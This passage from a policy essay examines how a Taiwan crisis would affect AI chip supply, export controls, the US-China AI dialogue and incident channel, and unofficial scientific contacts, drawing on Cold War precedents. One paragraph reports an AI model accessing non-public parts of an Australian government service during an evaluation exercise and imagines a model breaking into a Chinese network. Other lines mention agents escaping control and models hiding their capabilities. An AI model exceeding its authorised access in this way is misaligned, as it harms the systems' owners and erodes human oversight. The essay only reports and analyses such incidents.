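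Fabs also depend on regular deliveries of spare parts and on engineers from the foreign companies that make their machines. Some of those engineers would leave at the first sign of war, and flights carrying parts might stop. Western governments might also halt production to keep the fabs out of Chinese hands. Kumar cites reports from 2024 that ASML can switch off its most advanced machines remotely. He adds that the United States has considered evacuating TSMC's engineers if China invades, and that an article in a US Army journal advocated bombing the fabs.

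Production could stop without any of this. The Center for a New American Security's *When the Chips Are Down* (2022) describes a wargame the center ran in 2021, which began with corrupted code that shut three TSMC plants for two months and caused a global shortage. The shortage was the designers' premise rather than a result, but it shows how a political crisis could disrupt chip supply without any naval action.

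How long the loss lasts matters more than how it begins. After a quarantine, the fabs would still be standing and could restart once fuel and parts arrived. The fabs might not survive an invasion, and Cancian estimates that building comparable ones elsewhere could take a decade.

### Installed chips and new chips

A blockade would stop the flow of new chips, but AI companies could still train models and serve customers with the chips already in data centres, most of which are far from Taiwan.

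Suppose the world's AI compute would have grown 2.5-fold over a year without a crisis. If the starting level is 1, new chips would have added 1.5. Now suppose the crisis removes 90% of those additions. Only 0.15 arrives, so compute reaches

1 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.15

That is 46% of the 2.5 it would have reached. Both inputs are assumptions, and the table shows how the answer changes with them.

| Growth without a crisis | Share of new chips lost | Compute at the end | Share of trend |
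|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold in one year | 90% | 1.15 | 46% |
| 2.5-fold in one year | 50% | 1.75 | 70% |
| 4-fold in one year | 90% | 1.30 | 33% |
| 2.5-fold a year for two years | 90% | 1.53 | 24% |

Compute falls far below its trend in every row, but never below its starting level. It might grow slightly less than shown because some installed chips wear out. If 5% failed during the year, the first row would end at 1.10.

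Software would also keep improving. If better methods doubled what researchers could do with a given chip over the year, 1.15 units of hardware would do the work that 2.3 units did at the start. AI would therefore keep getting more capable through a year of blockade, but more slowly than without the crisis. The world would still have only 46% of the computing capacity it would otherwise have had, since software would have improved either way. The doubling is another assumption, and perhaps a generous one, because researchers need compute to test new methods.

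### What would happen to export controls

The United States uses export controls to keep the best AI chips away from China, and it tightened them shortly before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against a well-known loophole, in which Chinese companies rent chips abroad instead of buying them. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify who is using their chips (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing requirements, because the department thinks chips sent there are more likely to reach a forbidden destination.

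The rule is interim (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said it was the first rule they had seen from the department's export-control bureau that the bureau had not written itself (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). That leaves some doubt about how smoothly the bureau will enforce it.

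A crisis would almost certainly make the controls stricter on paper. China can buy chips up to Nvidia's H200, a second-tier model, if the seller gets a licence. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips. But the rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires exporters to certify that the United States has enough of the product and that making more for China will not take factory capacity from American customers. Exporters could not honestly certify either point during a severe shortage, so these sales would stop even if Washington did nothing.

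The controls would nevertheless lose much of their value as a safeguard. They give Washington influence because it can grant or withhold new chips. If hardly any new chips were available, it would have little to offer China in return for restraint or to threaten to withhold. Chips already in China or Southeast Asia would matter far more, and Washington cannot recall them.

The November rule might hold up better than the older ones because it covers the use of installed chips as well as sales. But it depends on cooperation from data-centre operators in countries such as Malaysia, whose governments might prefer to stay neutral in a war between their two largest trading partners. Smuggling would also become more profitable as chips became scarce. American officials already suspect a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. As of June 2026, Taiwan did not treat unauthorised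 exports of AI chips to China as a crime, although it was considering new curbs (The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026)).

### Whether anyone could still count the chips

Some proposals for an international agreement on AI depend on knowing where the chips are, because a country would need many of them to train a dangerous model in secret. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the few factories that make them, and each chip could report its location. This tracking is still mostly an idea. Tang mentions Senate bills that would ask the Commerce Department to track AI chips, but Congress has not passed them.

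A halt in production would make part of the inspectors' work easier, because the world's total number of chips would hardly change and inspectors could concentrate on finding existing ones. But most of those chips left the factory before anyone required tracking. If production had continued, trackable chips would soon have outnumbered them. If the world's compute grew 2.5-fold in a year and every new chip were trackable, 60% of compute would be trackable at the end of that year, compared with 13% in the blockade example.

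Governments would also have stronger reasons to hide their chips. A large data centre is a military target in wartime, so both countries might move equipment to secret or protected sites. A later agreement would then have to begin with a search for unrecorded chips.

### The American lead over China

Several plans for managing advanced AI assume that the United States will stay ahead of China, so that American companies can slow down for safety without being overtaken. CFR argues that competition over AI has made Taiwan more important to Washington, while China seems to be preparing to do without the island's factories. Chinese regulators are considering a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign chipmakers, including TSMC. If they adopt it, China would have less to lose from a blockade.

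The effect on the US lead depends on how many chips China can make for itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States starts with 10 units of compute and China with 2. Without a crisis, the United States adds 15 over a year and China adds 2, half from its own factories and half from foreign ones. The ratio rises from 5:1 to 6.25:1. With a blockade, the United States gets only a tenth of those 15 units and ends the year with 11.5. China loses its foreign supply but keeps its own and ends with 3, so the ratio falls to 3.8:1.

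If China's factories stopped too, China would stay at 2 units and the ratio would be 5.75 to 1, close to what it would have been without a crisis. That could happen because Chinese chipmakers also use foreign machines and chemicals, which an American-led coalition might cut off.

The evidence on Chinese production is mixed. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, and that China was probably "many years behind" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Bessent was defending the administration's chip policy at the time. The low orders suggest that Beijing values independence over having the best chips now, as one would expect of a government preparing for its supply to be cut off.

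The United States would therefore probably keep its lead in compute through a short crisis, but the lead would be smaller. Its lead in model quality is more fragile since, as CFR notes, most people measure it in months. American leaders who saw that lead shrinking would be less willing to let companies pause for safety tests.

### Whether a shortage would buy time

A chip shortage might improve safety by delaying the largest training runs. If the greatest danger is building superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, the delay would give researchers and governments more time to prepare. A blockade would limit compute far more than any treaty has, and it would limit both the United States and China without requiring them to trust each other. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that a war would slow AI by limiting compute.

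The blockade example gives a rough estimate of the time gained. Compute rises from 1 to 1.15 during the year of blockade, which would normally take about eight weeks at 2.5-fold annual growth. The world's hardware would therefore end the year about ten months behind schedule. If software doubles the value of each chip every year, hardware and software together would be only about six months behind.

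Even that may be too much, because companies and governments could use their chips differently. Suppose a country's largest training run normally takes a fifth of its compute, with the rest going to customers and smaller experiments. After a year of normal growth, the country would have 2.5 units of compute, and the largest run could use 0.2 × 2.5, or 0.5 units. Under a blockade it would have only 1.15 units, but a wartime government that took charge and devoted three-fifths of them to one project would give it 0.6 × 1.15, or 0.69 units. The most dangerous run could therefore be larger than in peacetime, even though the country had less than half the compute.

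A government at war might divert chips from training new models to analysing intelligence, planning operations and running cyberattacks. This would slow training, but it would also put existing models to military use sooner and with less testing. Safety researchers also need compute, and they would have to compete with the armed forces for it.

The narrowing gap between the two countries could also use up some of the time. When both expect steady growth, the one ahead can spend a few months on safety and stay ahead. In the example above, a year of blockade cuts China's disadvantage from 5:1 to less than 4:1, when it would otherwise have grown to more than 6:1. Chinese leaders might see a chance to catch up before the fabs restarted, and the Americans might feel they could no longer wait. Software written during the shortage could also run on the new chips as soon as they arrived, so the end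 of a blockade could bring a sudden jump in capability.

A shortage would probably still slow AI as a whole, and a longer disruption would slow it more. After two years at the same rate of loss, hardware would be about a year and a half behind schedule. If war destroyed the fabs, the delay could be several years. The case for welcoming a shortage is therefore strongest for a long and destructive war, but that is also when governments would find it hardest to use the extra time for talks or safety research. A quarantine of a few months would delay AI by less than that, and the damage to relations between Washington and Beijing could easily last longer.

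## What happens to official talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials have met only a few times to discuss AI and have agreed to little in writing. A Taiwan crisis would therefore do more damage to future agreements than to existing ones, since any agreement between the two governments to limit dangerous AI would have to come out of such official talks, which diplomats call Track 1. China has broken off other official talks in earlier crises, several of them over Taiwan, and those cases give some evidence of what might happen to talks on AI.

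### What the two governments have set up

According to an account from Fudan University, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start the AI talks at a summit in San Francisco in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva the following May to discuss AI, focusing on its military uses. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The two sides issued no joint statement.

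Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government put this in its own summary of the meeting, but neither agreed to let the other inspect anything.

The talks then lapsed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years after Geneva without another official round. Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the first new discussion took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry counts that discussion as part of the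 two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Later that week, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two leaders agreed on a continuing dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with a round due in November. They also agreed on an incident channel, a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". According to Wang's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), the two militaries agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications "as soon as possible".

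Bessent has given the fullest account of what the Americans want. After the New York talks, he said he hoped to agree on protocols for the main dangers, such as AI agents that escape control and non-state groups that misuse AI (信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, roughly "Bessent says China and the US will discuss AI safety again in Shenzhen in two months"). In November, he added that the two sides would compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plan does not include limits on AI development. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

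It is unclear whether the November round took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor AsiaOne's report of his interview afterwards mentions a session, though officials may have held one quietly. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count or what to do after a warning.

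Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but also much vaguer. Bessent referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to major operations. A drone that chose its own target in a skirmish would violate the first version but might comply with the second. Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, and did not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

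### How official contacts fared in earlier crises

A crisis could affect these arrangements quite differently. The dialogue depends on officials continuing to agree to meet, and the incident channel requires somebody to answer at a particular moment. Each government can keep to the understandings reached in Lima and Shenzhen without any contact, but it would then have trouble telling whether the other was doing the same.

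The table lists four episodes that give some idea of what to expect. Its entries for 1999, 2022 and 2024 are based on the suspensions that China's foreign ministry announced at the time.

| Crisis | What stopped | What continued | Time until talks resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999: American aircraft bomb China's embassy in Belgrade, killing three people | Senior military exchanges; arms-control talks; human rights dialogue | Ordinary diplomacy; negotiations over compensation | Military talks, 8 months; arms control, 14 months; human rights, 29 months |
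| April 2001: an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot | Most military contacts, largely on American orders | Negotiations over the American crew and plane; trade | Meeting on safety at sea, 5 months; senior defence talks, 20 months |
| August 2022: Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | Eight kinds of talks and cooperation | Ordinary diplomacy; trade and finance | Climate talks, 3 months; defence policy talks, 17 months; calls between regional commanders, 25 months |
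| July 2024: China objects to American arms sales to Taiwan | Arms-control talks | Military talks; meetings between leaders | Still suspended when Biden left office 6 months later |

The talks that were cancelled were usually recurring meetings. On 5 August 2022, two days after Pelosi left Taiwan, China's foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military meetings: calls between regional commanders, defence policy talks and consultations on safety at sea. It also suspended climate talks and cooperation on criminal cases, transnational crime, drugs and the return of illegal migrants. The climate talks had nothing to do with Taiwan or the armed forces, but China suspended them because Washington valued them.

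Agreements lasted better than the meetings that supported them. China cancelled the 2022 consultations on safety at sea but did not withdraw from the 1998 agreement that provides for them, or renounce the rules that the two militaries adopted in 2014 for encounters between their ships and aircraft. It may not have followed those rules, however. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American planes in two years, more than in the previous decade.

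In 2024, China stopped only the arms-control talks, which had been held once, in November 2023. That September, the two countries' regional commanders spoke for the first time since Pelosi's visit, and China warned the United States before it test-fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. In November, Biden and Xi reached their agreement on AI and nuclear weapons, the Lima statement, while China was still refusing to discuss nuclear arms control.

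The emergency lines have the worst record. The two countries set up a hotline between their presidents in 1998, but after the Belgrade bombing a year later, President Bill Clinton could not get Jiang Zemin on the phone for a week. In the first hours after the 2001 collision, the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, struggled to find any Chinese official who would take a call. American officials said that senior Chinese officers ignored calls from the Pentagon after Pelosi's visit. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart on the day an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The equipment worked in all these cases, as far as anyone knows, but nobody on the Chinese side was willing or authorised to use it.

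The United States has also broken off contact. After the 2001 collision, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, restricted military exchanges, and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, later postponed a trip to Beijing over the balloon. In most of the episodes in the table, China was responding to something the United States had done. If China instead acted first by imposing a quarantine on Taiwan, Congress might well press the White House to leave any talks then under way, much as Washington stopped arms-control talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

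### Why Beijing suspends talks

Suspending talks is a convenient signal for Beijing. It is stronger than a protest and much safer than a military move, people at home can see it, and China can reverse it at any time. It also penalises the United States for behaviour Beijing dislikes, provided that Washington wants the talks more than Beijing does. The underlying view is that good relations must come before communication. China's defence ministry expressed this fairly plainly after the balloon incident, when it said that it had refused the call because the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

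American officials tend to regard a hotline as a safety measure and its suspension as reckless, because they concluded from the Cold War that rivals need to talk most when relations are worst. Chinese strategists reply that crisis lines are like seat belts for a speeding driver, because they make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China's coast. If China wants them to leave, it has some reason to keep the encounters frightening.

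Slow decision-making may also explain the unanswered calls. A Chinese officer needs instructions from the Communist Party's leaders before saying anything to an American in a crisis, and the leaders need time to agree on what happened. Xi's purges of the military leadership could make this slower, although he might also decide faster with fewer colleagues to consult.

The two governments brought the same difference in outlook to the first AI talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing seemed to see them as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, like the old climate dialogue. Washington, which put the National Security Council and the State Department in charge, saw them as a way to manage specific risks. The comparison with climate is not reassuring, because Beijing suspended the climate talks in August 2022. If Beijing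 values AI talks mainly as a sign of good relations, suspending them is an obvious way for it to show that relations have worsened.

### What a Taiwan crisis would do to the AI talks

A quarantine of Taiwan would probably end the dialogue, and something much smaller could also stop it. The visit that led to the eight suspensions in 2022 lasted less than a day. Approving the arms package that Trump has been holding back might be enough, since it is larger than the sales that China objected to in 2024.

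The AI dialogue now belongs to the trade talks, which may protect it for as long as both economies need them. Diplomats and security officials handled the Geneva round, whereas Bessent and He Lifeng are responsible for tariffs and farm purchases, and China left trade and finance off its list in 2022. But a quarrel about tariffs could now end the AI dialogue without any crisis over Taiwan. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the September summit extended the trade truce by only two months. The trade talks would also not protect the dialogue during a blockade, when the two countries would probably be imposing sanctions on each other.

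The AI dialogue could take longer to resume than the crisis itself lasts. Defence policy talks took 17 months to return after Pelosi's visit. If a quarantine lasted six months and the AI dialogue then took another 17 to return, the two governments would go 23 months without a session. But the dialogue had already lapsed for 28 months, from May 2024 to September 2026, and no military crisis caused that gap.

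This weakens the case for treating a Taiwan crisis as the main threat to the talks. In the earlier illustration, each safeguard had only about a 3% chance of failing without a crisis. Official talks evidently have a much higher chance, since a change of president and a trade war can be enough to make them fail. A crisis would still make these already unreliable talks more likely to fail, and their failure would coincide with that of other safeguards.

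The incident channel raises a harder problem, because it would matter most in a crisis. It might have to handle incidents like one described in EconoTimes, in which one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. That incident involved an American ally in peacetime. Suppose instead that an American model broke into a Chinese government network in the third week of a blockade. The White House would want to tell Beijing that this was an accident and that nobody had ordered it. Beijing would have reason to doubt that explanation, because a government preparing a real cyberattack would say the same thing.

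Such a warning would be believable only if the two sides had already agreed on what it should contain and how the recipient could check it. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argues that they still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and any common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. They would presumably settle these questions in the dialogue. If the dialogue stopped before then, the channel might remain open but be of little use, a small cascading failure within the larger common-cause failure.

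Reporting an accident would also mean admitting to an enemy that the government had lost control of a model, and might reveal what the model could do. Even for peacetime talks, Kyle Chan of Brookings, also quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive. In wartime, almost everything about a frontier model would be sensitive.

Neither government would need to renounce the Lima and Shenzhen understandings, and probably neither would. The Lima understanding, on nuclear weapons, has a good chance of lasting in practice. No leader wants to let a machine decide to start a nuclear war, so each has a reason to keep the promise whatever the other does. Commanders may, however, come to see compliance with the Shenzhen understanding as a handicap. If jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, the drone can either abort its mission or continue without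 human control, and a navy that is losing ships will be tempted to let it continue. Neither side could verify that the other's drones still had operators, and each might assume they did not.

### Whether a crisis could bring the two sides together

Crises have sometimes created channels instead of destroying them. The best example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Messages between the two governments took hours to arrive during the crisis, and the Soviet ambassador later recalled handing his telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link, the original hotline. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

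That was possible partly because the crisis was short and ended in a bargain. The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles, and the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. It also helped that both leaders were badly frightened, stayed in office, and could claim to have gained something. They had kept exchanging letters throughout the crisis, so they did not have to restore contact first.

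Negotiators had been working on the test ban since 1958 and had got stuck on inspections for underground tests. In 1963 they left those tests out and banned only the kinds that each side could detect from a distance. Each country gave up little, since both could go on testing underground, and did. Earlier crises had only harmed the negotiations. When the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, a summit that might have advanced the ban collapsed. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union resumed testing after a pause of almost three years.

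AI has no equivalent of that half-finished treaty. Officials have not drafted limits on training that they could adopt after a scare, and nobody can detect a training run from another continent as easily as a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. A properly staffed incident channel with agreed procedures is a more realistic hope, since it would be cheap and require no inspections. Taiwan may also be harder to bargain over than Cuba was. Khrushchev could bring his missiles home, but Xi regards Taiwan as part of China and would find it much harder to back down publicly.

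The two countries' own history offers some support for the hopeful view. China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, and the agreement on safety at sea and the presidential hotline followed in 1998. At the San Francisco summit in 2023, the two governments restored the military talks that China had cancelled after Pelosi's visit and began the AI talks. They do repair official contacts after a crisis, and sometimes add new ones. But each time this took well over a year, and the confrontation had died down before they started.

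A collision at sea that killed a few sailors and alarmed both leaders could follow that pattern, and might produce a better channel for handling incidents than the one they have now. A quarantine that lasted months would not follow it, because neither side could treat the crisis as over while Chinese coast guard ships were still turning back Taiwan's cargo.

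## Whether contacts between scientists survive a great-power crisis

American and Chinese AI experts also meet outside official talks. Everyone in a Track 2 dialogue attends as a private expert, though many are former officials. Track 1.5 dialogues include serving officials as well. Neither kind can commit a government to anything, so a government that has walked out of official talks can let these dialogues continue without appearing to back down.

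Unofficial contacts can do things that official talks cannot. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, says that people in government have no time for 100 hours of discussion or 50-page studies. Private experts can try out a proposal that no government has approved, and both governments can deny any connection if it goes badly. Scientists can compare technical findings, such as a better way to test whether a model hides what it can do, before diplomats have agreed on an agenda. People who have met for years also know whom to call in an emergency, which could help if officials stopped answering the phone, as Chinese officials did in 1999 and 2001.

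### The AI dialogues of 2025 and 2026

The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the nonprofit Safe AI Forum organises. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* lists participants including three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao), and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The group met near Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025. Many of the same people return each time. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* shows that Yao, for example, signed the statements from the first three meetings.

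Those statements are the main results. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the scientists in Beijing recommended red lines for AI development, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. In Venice they called AI safety a "global public good", and in Shanghai they discussed misalignment, the danger that an AI system will pursue goals its developers did not intend. The statements are not binding, but they show that leading scientists in both countries can agree on the dangers AI poses.

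An overlapping group met on 18 and 19 May 2026 for a scientific exchange on AI safety. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a steering committee that includes Bengio, Yao, Zhang, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, which American AI companies founded. All of them took part as individuals.

Other dialogues are closer to policy. Edelman attends one that Brookings has run with Tsinghua University in Beijing for about seven years. In May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva, experts with close government ties held a separate, more detailed exchange in Thailand, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a four-day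 meeting in Beijing in October 2025. The meeting was the eighth in its series and also covered semiconductors. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes an August 2026 meeting in Beijing between Chinese government agencies, think tanks and an American group that included the Asia Society.

Several of these meetings took place during the 28 months when the two governments held no official AI talks, which is good evidence that informal contacts can outlast official ones. The Brookings dialogue also survived the suspensions that followed Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. Ryan Hass, another American participant, recalls sessions that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden progress. But the two countries were not in a military confrontation during the 28-month gap, and both governments were content to let the experts meet.

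The effect of the meetings is harder to establish. In CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast from the Tsinghua centre that helps run the Brookings dialogue, Chinese participants discuss the value of shared terminology and the dangers of building AI into missile-warning and command systems. Biden and Xi addressed a related danger in their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. The private discussions may have contributed to that statement, but nobody has shown that it would have been different without them.

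### What happened to scientific contacts in earlier crises

The cases below differ in which government objected, and in whether the scientists themselves wanted to go on meeting.

| Contact | What happened to the meetings | Access to leaders | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth Conference, October 1962 | Went on during the Cuban missile crisis | An American participant later met both Kennedy and Khrushchev | The delegates had already arrived, and both leaders wanted another channel |
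| Chinese scientists at the Pugwash Conferences, after 1960 | Stopped for about 25 years | None through this channel | China's quarrel with the Soviet Union |
| American and Soviet academies of sciences, from 1980 | Joint seminars stopped; arms-control meetings began in 1981 | Strong on the Soviet side by the mid-1980s | American scientists' protests, and a separate committee for arms control |
| American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories, 1999 | Ended | Direct, through government laboratories | Suspicion of espionage |
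| Western and Russian science, from 2022 | Most institutional ties ended; a few large projects continued | Little | Western boycotts, and treason prosecutions in Russia |

The Dartmouth Conference brought prominent Americans and Soviets together for several days of private conversation. Stewart's *Six Decades of US-Russia Citizen Dialogue* dates the third meeting, in Andover, Massachusetts, to 21 to 27 October 1962. On the second evening, Kennedy announced that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba. The day after the meeting closed, Khrushchev agreed to remove them. The meeting survived partly by luck, because the Soviet delegates were already in the United States. If the organisers had planned it for November, the delegates might have needed new permission from Moscow and visas from an American government that had just come close to war with theirs.

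The most important result came afterwards, when Norman Cousins, the magazine editor who had founded the conference, worked as an intermediary between Kennedy, Khrushchev and Pope John XXIII. Graham (1973), in *Dartmouth Gives Its Name to U.S.—Soviet Understanding*, reports that Cousins traced this work to the discussions at Andover. The historian Peter Kuznick describes the work in American University's *Norman Cousins*. Khrushchev had written to Kennedy after the crisis with sweeping proposals for ending the Cold War, and Kennedy had replied without much enthusiasm. In December 1962, at Kennedy's request, Cousins spent more than three hours with Khrushchev to convince him that Kennedy also wanted better relations. He went back in April 1963, reported Khrushchev's frustration to the White House and urged Kennedy to give a speech about peace. Kennedy gave it that June, two months before the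 test ban.

Kuznick may be too generous in crediting Cousins with making the thaw possible, because both leaders had just been badly frightened and were already exchanging letters. Still, Cousins could explain each leader's doubts to the other without either having to admit them officially. He could do so because Kennedy sent him and Khrushchev agreed to see him.

The talks lasted for decades but did not always take place when they were most needed. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Off the Record* says they helped keep communication open through the U-2 incident, the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Vietnam War. But the first conference took place almost six months after the Soviet Union shot down the U-2, and none took place during the Berlin crisis. There was also no conference between July 1964 and January 1969, when the United States was sending hundreds of thousands of soldiers to Vietnam.

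### Pugwash and the need for official permission

The Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, brought scientists from both sides of the Cold War together to discuss nuclear weapons. Rotblat (2001) recalls in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that the organisers had invited scientists to a first meeting in New Delhi in December 1956, but cancelled it because of the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. They met seven months later in the Canadian village of Pugwash, where the businessman Cyrus Eaton had offered to pay for a meeting.

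Pugwash held up better once it was established. Its scientists met in Vermont in September 1961, soon after the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing, and in London a month before the Cuban missile crisis. In London, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic instruments that could detect underground nuclear tests without needing as many foreign inspectors. Khrushchev offered that December to allow a few of them on Soviet soil. The test ban did not cover underground tests, so neither side installed the instruments under it, but the proposal had reached Khrushchev from a private meeting in about three months.

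It could travel that fast because the Soviet participants were close to the state. Kraft and Sachse (2020) explain in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* that communist governments chose scientists they considered reliable, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards. Western participants were freer to criticise their governments but often had less access to them. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista uses the term "paradox of state strength" for the fact that scientists in a centralised state can reach decision-makers more easily even though they can speak less freely.

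Such scientists did not always simply speak for their governments. In 1960 the head of the Soviet group, Alexander Topchiev, formally asked Pugwash to join a disarmament congress in Moscow that the Soviet government was planning as propaganda. Rotblat argued against it and won. Topchiev then thanked him privately, because he knew Pugwash would be useless to the Soviet government if the West stopped trusting it.

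Evangelista also argues that American scientists used Pugwash and related meetings to persuade Soviet colleagues that missile defences would speed up the arms race. The head of the Soviet delegation seems to have changed his mind during 1964. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting such defences. If the meetings contributed to the treaty, they took eight years to do so, which is far too slow to help during a blockade.

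China's record at Pugwash supports the sceptics. The physicist Zhou Peiyuan attended the first conference, but Chinese scientists stopped coming after 1960, as China fell out with the Soviet Union, and did not return until the mid-1980s. Governments negotiated nearly every major nuclear treaty of the Cold War during their absence. Chinese scientists could not go abroad without the state's consent, so friendships with foreign colleagues were not enough to keep them attending.

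Western governments could also make participation difficult. Kraft and Sachse describe how suspicion of left-wing sympathies scared American funders away from Pugwash. Its American members eventually refused Eaton's money because his friendship with Khrushchev had become a political liability.

### When scientists or security agencies end the contact

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 and the following month exiled Andrei Sakharov, its most famous dissident physicist, to the closed city of Gorky. The American government cut back official scientific exchanges. The US National Academy of Sciences, a private body, independently suspended joint seminars with the Soviet academy to protest Sakharov's treatment. Thousands of individual scientists joined boycotts.

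The American academy kept arms control apart from the quarrel. It set up a committee on the subject in 1980, which began regular meetings with Soviet scientists in 1981. The Dartmouth organisers added a smaller working group on arms control in 1983, which met 15 times in ten years. These contacts produced results after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, because he listened to several of the Soviet participants. In July 1986, five months before Sakharov returned to Moscow, American seismologists working with a private environmental group set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site, under an agreement with the Soviet academy. The American and Soviet governments had failed for decades to agree on anything similar.

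Contacts between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories did not last as long. In the mid-1990s the three American weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) began working with their Chinese counterpart on ways to verify arms-control agreements and protect nuclear material from theft. In 1998 the two sides held a joint demonstration in Beijing of equipment for protecting nuclear material. On 25 May 1999, a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox published a report that accused China of stealing American warhead designs and described scientific exchanges as one of the ways China gathered secrets.

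The weapons laboratories' programme did not recover. Few American officials wanted to defend it, Congress restricted visits to the laboratories, and the Chinese scientists had little reason to return to hosts who suspected them of spying. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before prosecutors dropped all but one of 59 charges. The Cox Report may not have been the only cause, because American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade less than three weeks before it came out. But official arms-control talks resumed after 14 months, while the laboratories' programme never did. Later cooperation on nuclear security went through China's civilian nuclear agency.

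This case is a bad sign for AI because the scientists were discussing safety with people who built the weapons, which made the meetings valuable but also easy to attack.

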